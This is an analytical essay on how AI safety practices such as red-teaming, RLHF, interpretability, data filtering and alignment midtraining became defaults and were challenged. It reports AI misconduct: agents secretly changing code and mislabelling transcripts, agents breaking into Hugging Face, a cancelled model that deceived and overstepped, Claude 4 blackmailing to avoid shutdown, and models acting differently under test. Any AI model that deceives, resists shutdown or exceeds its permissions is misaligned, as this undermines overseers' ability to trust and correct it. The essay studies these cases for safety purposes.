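*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues by analogy with ordinary software that no amount of testing can guarantee safety. A program with thirty yes-or-no branches in a row has over a billion possible paths, so testers try a sample and have to guess about the rest. A language model accepts any text, so it has even more possible inputs. The paper concludes that companies use red-teaming partly to manage public unease about a product whose safety nobody can guarantee. That may be true, but testing can't guarantee the safety of aircraft software either, and people trust that software because testing is only one of several safeguards.

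### Long tasks and the people around the model

Majumdar and colleagues have a different complaint, that AI developers borrowed simulated attacks from security practice but left out most of the work that surrounded them. Red teams used to question plans before anyone carried them out, and ask what the organisation had done, or failed to do, that could lead to failure. AI testers usually start once the model is finished. They look for flaws in it and seldom ask whether the company would notice misuse or what a malicious employee could do.

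Conversation is also a poor way to test an agent. Suppose an agent has an independent one in a thousand chance of overstepping its instructions at each step. A tester who looks at single steps will almost always see good behaviour, but the agent will overstep at least once in 39 percent of 500-step tasks. Groups of agents can also fail in ways that no test of one agent can find, since they can pass information to each other or divide up a task so that no single part looks suspicious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

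The organisation around a model can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, mentions that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. A tester who chats with the model is unlikely to discover such a gap, and even less likely to learn why nobody noticed it for so long.

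Defenders of current practice can reply that red-teaming has widened a lot since 2023. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other organisations put leading models to work as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. In some simulations the agents secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, which nobody could find by collecting single answers.

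Testers have also begun to look at the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the agents they use internally and whether such agents could start to operate outside the company's control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much closer to a safety case than to a success rate, because it builds its argument about misalignment from eight separate claims. Some concern what the models can do in secret, others concern monitoring, and one is that the company has thought of all the important threats.

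A model in a realistic simulation may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. If a model has learned more about how researchers test models, its good behaviour in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### Was the chat format an accident?

Some of the narrowness was probably unavoidable. The models of 2022 could do little except talk, so most of their faults showed in what they said. The Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4 shows that testing for autonomous action was possible but that there was not yet much to find, and if the whole field had tested agents in 2022, it would mainly have learned that they did not work.

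Leaving the organisation out of red-teaming was more contingent. Security teams had tested whole organisations for decades, and people at the leading laboratories knew this because some of them had signed the 2018 report. Perez was the first author of DeepMind's 2022 study and a co-author of Anthropic's, so the two studies were not separate discoveries of the chat format.

The narrow format had one practical advantage, which is that a conversation that provokes a bad answer can go straight into training. Spelda and Stritecky describe a cycle in which testers find prompts that expose gaps left by training, the developer retrains the model on them, and the testers try again. Anthropic's workers even compared pairs of replies, as raters do for RLHF. A report that the security staff ignored an alarm is at least as useful, but nobody can train a model on it. Red-teaming therefore took the form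 that suited the chat assistant and preference training, an example of what David called technical interrelatedness.

Red-teaming does not seem to have become locked in to its early format. Testers moved on to agents within about three years, once there were agents worth testing, and they didn't have to give up the old format first. Automated success rates do have increasing returns, like benchmark scores, because each new result can be compared with more earlier ones. But if many of these comparisons are invalid, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, part of that advantage is imaginary, and researchers who realise this have less reason to keep using the rates.

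### What a test can now stop

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

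After GPT-4o's flattery caused trouble in 2025, OpenAI promised to hold back models for this kind of reason, and the cancellation suggests that it meant it. The faults matter most in long tasks, so the tests that led to the cancellation looked for much more than forbidden answers.

OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and set the standard, and it confirmed its decision to scrap Astra 6.1 only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product goes on sale. A company that reached the opposite decision on the same results could have released the model, and the public might never have known how close the decision was.

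Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors have much to audit yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model better behaved or just better at those benchmarks.

METR's work with Anthropic illustrates what outsiders can and cannot find out. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary that went into the model's system card, though METR approved the final text.

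In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report to work from, and called their review "relatively lightweight". For its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had access to more, including a draft of a critical internal review and interviews with key employees.

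Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

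This agreement is worrying. If a model is safe because it is weak, the conclusion no longer applies once a stronger model arrives, and the tests that should detect the danger are the ones the reviewers did not trust. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review.

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment, this time of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had better access, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of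 mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers have to take METR's word for much of this instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

### What chemical plants and airlines do

Other industries where failures can kill people rely on two practices that AI developers have only begun to copy. One is hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could fail before it does. Chemical companies have long used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant's design one pipe or vessel at a time, using guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to identify ways each part could deviate from its intended operation. "No flow" might result from a blocked pipe, and "reverse flow" from a failed valve. For each deviation,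 the team records the causes, the consequences and any safeguards.

The method would transfer fairly well to agents. Suppose an agent has to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. Under "no", it never runs the tests but reports that it did. Under "more", it also changes files nobody mentioned, and under "other than", it edits the tests instead of the program. The team would then apply the same words to the safeguards. For "no monitoring", they would ask who would notice if a classifier stopped covering what it should, and how soon. Anthropic would have benefited from asking this eleven months earlier.

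Hazard analysis depends on a description of how the parts work, and nobody has one for the inside of a large neural network. A team can list the ways an agent might go wrong without knowing how likely they are. It still needs testers to find that out, and they may also find failures that were not on the list. But the permissions, monitors and people around the model can be analyzed as readily as a chemical plant, and red-teaming by conversation leaves them out.

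The other practice is reporting incidents, including those that did no harm. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

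Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they reveal patterns earlier. They also come from real use, where there is no test for a model to recognise. The system works because people have little to lose by reporting and because NASA can't punish them. It also helps that an airline can explain how its plane almost hit a mountain without telling competitors anything useful. An AI company that explains what its agent managed to do may reveal a lot to competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment. An AI version would therefore need an organisation that can read the full account in confidence and publish the fault without the details a rival could use.

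## What keeps the defaults in place across laboratories, funders and law?

An organisation that collected reports of near misses from AI companies would need trained staff, steady funding and probably a law to protect the companies that reported to it. The existing defaults already have some of this support. If each laboratory that uses a method makes it easier for the next one to find software, hire people or satisfy a regulator, the method has increasing returns across the field. It could then last even after many researchers lost confidence in it.

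### Software, data and ratings

A small research group rarely starts with a base model. Spelda and Stritecky point out that anyone can download a good instruction-following model and fine-tune it cheaply on a powerful home computer. Such a model comes with the assistant format and usually some preference training. A group that wanted to start from something else would have to do much more of the training itself. This is probably the strongest case of increasing returns in the field's tools, because every company that releases such a model makes the assistant cheaper for everyone who builds on it.

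Training software has a weaker effect. Hugging Face's free library TRL has ready-made programs for supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and newer kinds of reinforcement learning, which makes switching between methods easier. Published recipes can also spread departures from the default. Spelda and Stritecky describe a recipe by Nathan Lambert and colleagues that uses DPO to train the model on preferences and uses checkable answers to improve its mathematics, and neither step needs a reward model.

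Researchers can also reuse other people's data. Anthropic published many of the comparisons it had used to train its 2022 assistant, along with its crowdworkers' red-teaming conversations, so a university group can study preference training without hiring raters. But comparisons go out of date, because they record which of two old answers somebody preferred, and a newer model may make mistakes that appear in neither.

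Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI sell human judgments to developers. A supplier that has recruited and trained thousands of raters can serve its next customer more cheaply, which favours methods that need raters. But the same people can write example answers or check a model's reasoning, so the supplier doesn't need its customers to keep using comparisons. Most of the contracts are private, and outsiders can't tell how much this market affects what developers choose.

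### Jobs and grants

On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic says the team tries to implement the ideal "assistant" persona for its models. Once a default is part of a team's job, the company pays and recruits people to work on it without anyone having to argue for it again. One recruit was Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was moving to help design Claude's character. This is only one career, and it also shows that people can change subject without much trouble.

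*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Its part titled *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 33 papers on reverse engineering (taking a model apart to find out how its pieces produce its behaviour), 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting what a model knows but doesn't say. The survey estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses simpler tools on immediate safety problems. With so few people, a decision by one or two employers can noticeably change what the field works on.

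Training programmes could reproduce the defaults if newcomers learned only what their supervisors already did, but at least one project questioned a default. Jasmine Shone, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, co-wrote a study of whether researchers could do without the trained tools that much interpretability work had come to depend on.

Funding may change direction more slowly than researchers do. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) reviews research on grants in other sciences and concludes that funders usually take up a new approach later than conferences and journals do. Grants last for years, and review panels tend to mark down novel proposals, partly because a new line of work has few qualified reviewers. None of that research is about AI safety, where a lot of the work happens inside companies. A company can reassign its researchers mid-year, whereas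 an academic with a three-year grant to improve reward models will probably work on them for the full three years.

### What happened to the experts of 2012

AI safety is too young to show what its senior researchers do when a method they have mastered goes out of date. Machine learning went through such a change after 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest and deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. Bao and colleagues took 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there up to 2022. On average, these researchers had been publishing for more than a decade when the change came.

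Its main measure, persistence, is how closely a researcher's papers in one year resemble their earlier ones. A language model converted the titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers used these to score similarity from 0 to 100, with an average of about 41. A person who kept working on an old problem but began using deep learning would count as having moved. The measure of impact was a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference in the same year, with 100 at the top.

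Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more, but other people cited that work less. After 2012, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a 1.8-point fall in citation rank. These estimates compare different years in the same person's career and adjust for past performance and for the number and standing of co-authors. The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, so someone who ignored deep learning at first would have had little warning before it grew, reaching 2.8 points by 2022.

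The most productive researchers stayed closest to their old work. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, and people in long-standing teams also persisted more. Ten more points of citation rank were associated with only 0.15 more points of persistence, which suggests that a steady flow of papers held people back more than fame did. Bao and colleagues note that staying put may have been rational, because prolific researchers had the most output to lose. They also cite plate tectonics, which senior geologists accepted sooner than their juniors, as evidence that seniority doesn't always slow people down.

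The study can't prove that persistence caused the lower citations. The number of researchers in the yearly data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, mainly because junior, less productive and less cited people dropped out, although correcting for this made the citation penalty slightly larger. Declining topics explain about a fifth of the penalty. In a separate comparison of 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent members published 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was about one point and could have been chance.

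The field changed even though many of its most productive members were slow to follow. Deep learning's pioneers started their own conference, ICLR, in 2013, and over the next decade the subjects of papers at NeurIPS and ICML became steadily more like those at ICLR. Expertise in an old method discourages people from leaving it but gives newcomers no reason to adopt it, so it can slow a change without producing lock-in.

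AI safety researchers may be slower to recognise a better method than computer vision researchers were. AlexNet beat its rivals on a test that most researchers in its field already accepted, but scores on safety benchmarks are much harder to interpret, so a senior safety researcher could reasonably doubt a rival method for longer.

### Which methods the law names

A company can drop a test that its engineers find useless, unless the law requires it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to making red-teaming a legal requirement. It defined red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

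Later rules vary in how much they specify:

| Rule | What developers must do | Does it fix a method? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | Report the results of red-teaming | It named red-teaming but left the details to a standards agency |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, including by adversarial testing | It names a kind of test, but no format |
| EU code of practice | Use up-to-date evaluations that suit the risk | No; red-teaming is one example among several |
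| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

The EU's act is the strictest about method, because a developer of a very powerful model can't replace adversarial testing entirely with something like a written hazard analysis. But adversarial testing can mean a conversation with a chatbot or a simulated attack on a whole company. The code of practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the act, also mentions benchmarks, simulations and controlled trials of how much a model helps people.

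The state laws mostly require developers to explain their practices. Under SB 53, a company that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which is a small burden on a developer that wants to change its methods. The audits in Illinois could do more to keep existing methods in place over time, because an auditor needs something definite to check and may find a familiar test score easier to assess than a new kind of argument.

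The order's revocation in January 2025 is a rough test of whether law was keeping red-teaming in use. Companies kept red-teaming their models afterward and extended the practice to agents, so they evidently had other reasons for it.

One such reason may be the need to reassure people, which Spelda and Stritecky see as part of red-teaming's purpose. They point out that companies also announce large research programmes, tacitly admitting that current methods fall short. If officials and customers come to expect responsible developers to red-team, the next company has a reason to do it too, even if it would otherwise have chosen another method. That would be a form of increasing returns, but company announcements are only indirect evidence for it. They show what developers think will reassure people, and a regulator might have been just as happy with another kind of test.

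### "Foundational imprints"

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mainly criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose power to AI without much resistance. It also introduces the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in how later models behave and how companies deploy them. Examples include the choice of training data and the order of priority among a model's instructions.

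Jedlička supports the idea with examples rather than a test. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese rules on AI-generated content. Elon Musk and his company xAI have described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". These cases show that governments and owners can shape a model, but they don't show that an early choice lasted. Every new Chinese model has to follow the rules in force at its release, so it might refuse the same questions even if its developer had started from scratch. A researcher looking for an imprint would need a case in which the rules or the owner changed but the behaviour stayed the same. The experiments in which a model passed its attitudes to student models through ordinary-looking text are closer to this, but they concern training data and provide little evidence about governance.

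Jedlička uses the history of the railways to show how a single political event can steer a whole industry. In his account, an act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over gauges in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. The case also shows that companies with a lot of incompatible track could still change it under enough pressure. Jedlička treats such comparisons as aids to thinking, and he expects American, European and Chinese AI to develop differently because their institutions differ. If he is right, early choices might leave several regional traditions instead of one standard.

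### How interpretability changed direction

Interpretability looked like a good candidate for lock-in. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, reverse engineering grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. They had specialised software, a large body of papers and the ambitious shared aim of explaining completely how a network works.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its main focus and now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who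 reads only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Anthropic's investigators also wanted to know what had driven the model's decisions in incidents they were examining, including ones in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

The change was easy largely because the team already had what it needed for the new work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) had described a tool that turns a model's internal numbers, called activations, into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus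 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The team also published its code, along with trained versions for popular open models, which makes it easier for others to take up the new work.

The researchers could use the same skills and the same access to Claude's activations to study a different question. Most researchers in the study of deep learning likewise moved some distance from their old work without abandoning it. The team also didn't need permission from anyone outside the company. Some customers' software relies on Claude's refusals, but none relied on a complete explanation of Claude, and no law required one.

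A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind. The team wanted to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on practical test tasks. Disappointing results had contributed to the change. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists among DeepMind's publications a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into simpler, more meaningful parts. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field's aim was probably dead.

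The two teams did not reach this view independently. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests as an influence on his thinking. He and Jack Lindsey had also both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint research agenda that already listed monitoring and auditing among the field's uses. Close contact between laboratories spread RLHF as a default, but it can also help to spread a departure from a default, as it did here.

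Some researchers think the new direction has its own risks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if teams judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks, they will keep whatever beats simpler methods and drop work that produces only understanding. It also points out that a tool that describes activations in words can produce made-up descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that tools for monitoring activations are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The objection to judging interpretability by practical results has some force, since judging research by a score helped make it harder for unfashionable methods to survive elsewhere in machine learning. But Anthropic's team has kept some basic research on how models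 think and generalise.

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a mistake had discouraged the field. Early researchers found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together almost arbitrarily, so nobody could read them without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata believed this too, but now thinks the evidence was misread. The image model everyone studied had design problems that made its last layers look incoherent. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

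If this is right, sparse autoencoders and similar tools are popular partly because of the faults of one early model, which would be a clear case of a small event with lasting effects. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the practical evidence so far is mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested ordinary neurons in language models and found that they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no labels. Complete explanation may therefore be more achievable than it seemed when the two teams began to turn away from it.

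## Which other ways of training models were passed over?

A neglected method of training models is harder to revisit than a neglected method of interpreting them, because researchers have to train a model with it first, whereas they can interpret networks that already exist. By the time RLHF spread in 2022 and 2023, researchers had also thought of changing the text a model learns from, giving human judges AI help with work they couldn't check alone, and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of its final answer.

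### Tagging good and bad text

Post-training has to discourage a model from using things it has already learned, such as insults. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to shape the model from the start. In their most successful method, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and a program put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict the marked text, so it still learned what insults look like, but also that they follow the "bad" marker. To use the model, the researchers started the text with the "good" marker.

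On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting the worst text also worked well, but it reduced the model's general ability more on two of the three tasks. Other models had ordinary training for the first half or nine-tenths of the run and feedback only for the rest, and they never caught up with models that had feedback throughout. When an automated attacker tried to make the models leak personal information, the model trained with markers throughout did as badly after ten rounds as the model given feedback late did after one.

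The models had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because their version did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that markers beat RLHF done well. The paper appeared in February 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Tagging was therefore not a proven alternative when the laboratories chose RLHF. A developer who dislikes the effect of the markers also has to train the whole model again, while post-training is much cheaper to repeat. Google did use similar markers in part of PaLM 2's training data that year.

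### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers have long removed some text before training, usually with simple rules that drop certain websites or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). More recent filters target particular kinds of dangerous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. In the fuller version of their filter, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and a classifier decided which of those to discard. This used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

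The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't stop people from fine-tuning them.

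In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. The models filtered by token also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though their lack of medical knowledge could have made such questions harder to recognise.

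Filtering does little about information that reaches the model later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined such facts with fine-tuning. An agent that can browse the web therefore gets less protection from filtering than a chatbot without tools. Filtering also doesn't give a model better motives.

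For keeping a downloadable model from helping with a particular weapon, filtering looks better than post-training alone, and it costs little. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as labeling so much text accurately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers removed sexual content and personal information and plan filters for individual harms, but still gave it separate safety post-training. Some companies may hesitate to remove more because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that large models can benefit even from text that looks worthless. That result concerns poor writing, though, and a weapons filter removes a much smaller and more specific part of the data.

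Researchers could have built a classifier to read documents in 2022, so filtering could probably have come sooner. Rathi and Radford say researchers have mostly neglected filtering.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Nostalgebraist worried that warnings about dangerous AI would shape the assistant's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Two got extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. The models then chose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successor, where the bad option was to make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

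| Training text | Questions that the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model given good examples. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

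A complete training run took about 20,000 hours on a top-end graphics chip, even for models this small. But adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base training worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models trained the shorter way made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the others. A developer can therefore add this step to a base model it already has.

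The test was easy in some ways. The models picked one of two options, the extra documents described the same sort of dilemma, and nobody trained the models with reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The good examples still helped a little on the multiple-choice questions. On most tests that resembled real chats, good and bad examples led to similar scores, and in agent tasks neither made a significant difference on average.

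In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that when Claude had to act as an agent, it therefore fell back on how AIs tend to behave in its pretraining text, where much of the writing about AIs is science fiction. This is direct evidence that safety training on chats did not carry over reliably to agents.

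To change the model's default behaviour, Anthropic trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Misbehaviour in such scenarios fell further, to about zero, with a small set of ordinary post-training chats in which Claude helps a user think through an ethical dilemma. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

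Documents can also determine which lesson a model draws from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took two copies of a small Llama model and trained them on different documents. One set explained certain tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a belief in affordable things, and the other explained them by a fondness for America. Both copies were then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed those tastes. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. In a test of harmful behaviour by agents, the method cut the rate from 68 to 5 percent in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning in the style of deliberative alignment, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent. With enough of that fine-tuning,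 however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily undo the effect. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then taught it to choose ships for trading voyages, using 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter as before, so someone who only chatted with it would not have noticed the change.

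The documents seem to work when later training supports them or is neutral, and to fail when it works against them. This may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree. Anthropic found that the documents' effect survived reinforcement learning, but its training rewarded harmless behaviour and so supported the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded only correct answers. The companies also used different documents, so nobody can be sure which difference mattered.

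Adding such documents is cheap, and some results suggest that combining them with good post-training produces a better model than post-training alone. Kutasov and colleagues say the documents don't replace good reinforcement learning. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so more than one company is interested. Shaping behaviour before post-training took about three years to get from Korbak's tiny models to Claude, and part of that delay was unavoidable. Tice and colleagues used almost 15 million documents written by other language models, and no model in 2022 could have written them as well or as cheaply.

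### Help for the judge

The people who developed RLHF knew that some work would be too hard for raters to judge, and they had proposals for what to do next before RLHF was ready for products. These proposals are known collectively as scalable oversight.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, a person judging a plan for a dam, for example, would split the question into parts, such as the geology, the flood records and the cost, and give each part to a copy of a model. The person combines the answers, and developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person can then use copies of that stronger model to take on a harder question, and the cycle repeats. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, is closer to RLHF. Raters still compare two plans, but assistants that developers trained earlier in the same way help them, for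 instance by checking the sums.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides who wins. Their reasoning came from the theory of computation. To check directly whether White can force a win from some position in a board game, a judge would have to work through every reply to every move. But if two experts play the game out from that position, and both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who wins. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of questions this way (PSPACE) than by checking a single expert's proof (NP).

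Their first experiment used handwritten digits. Two programs arguing for different digits took turns revealing pixels to a judge, itself a simple program, which had to name the digit from six pixels. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the six pixels were chosen at random.

Arguments in words are messier, as Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 when they ran debates between people over physics puzzles. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem they met, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side builds a long, complicated case, and the honest side can't give a short, clear rebuttal even though the case is wrong. Under the earlier theory of debate, the honest debater might also have needed an impossibly large amount of computation to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient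 Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which a manageable amount is enough.

### One debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates on subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A judge who thinks such aircraft never existed has to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one is that it was only funding exploratory research.

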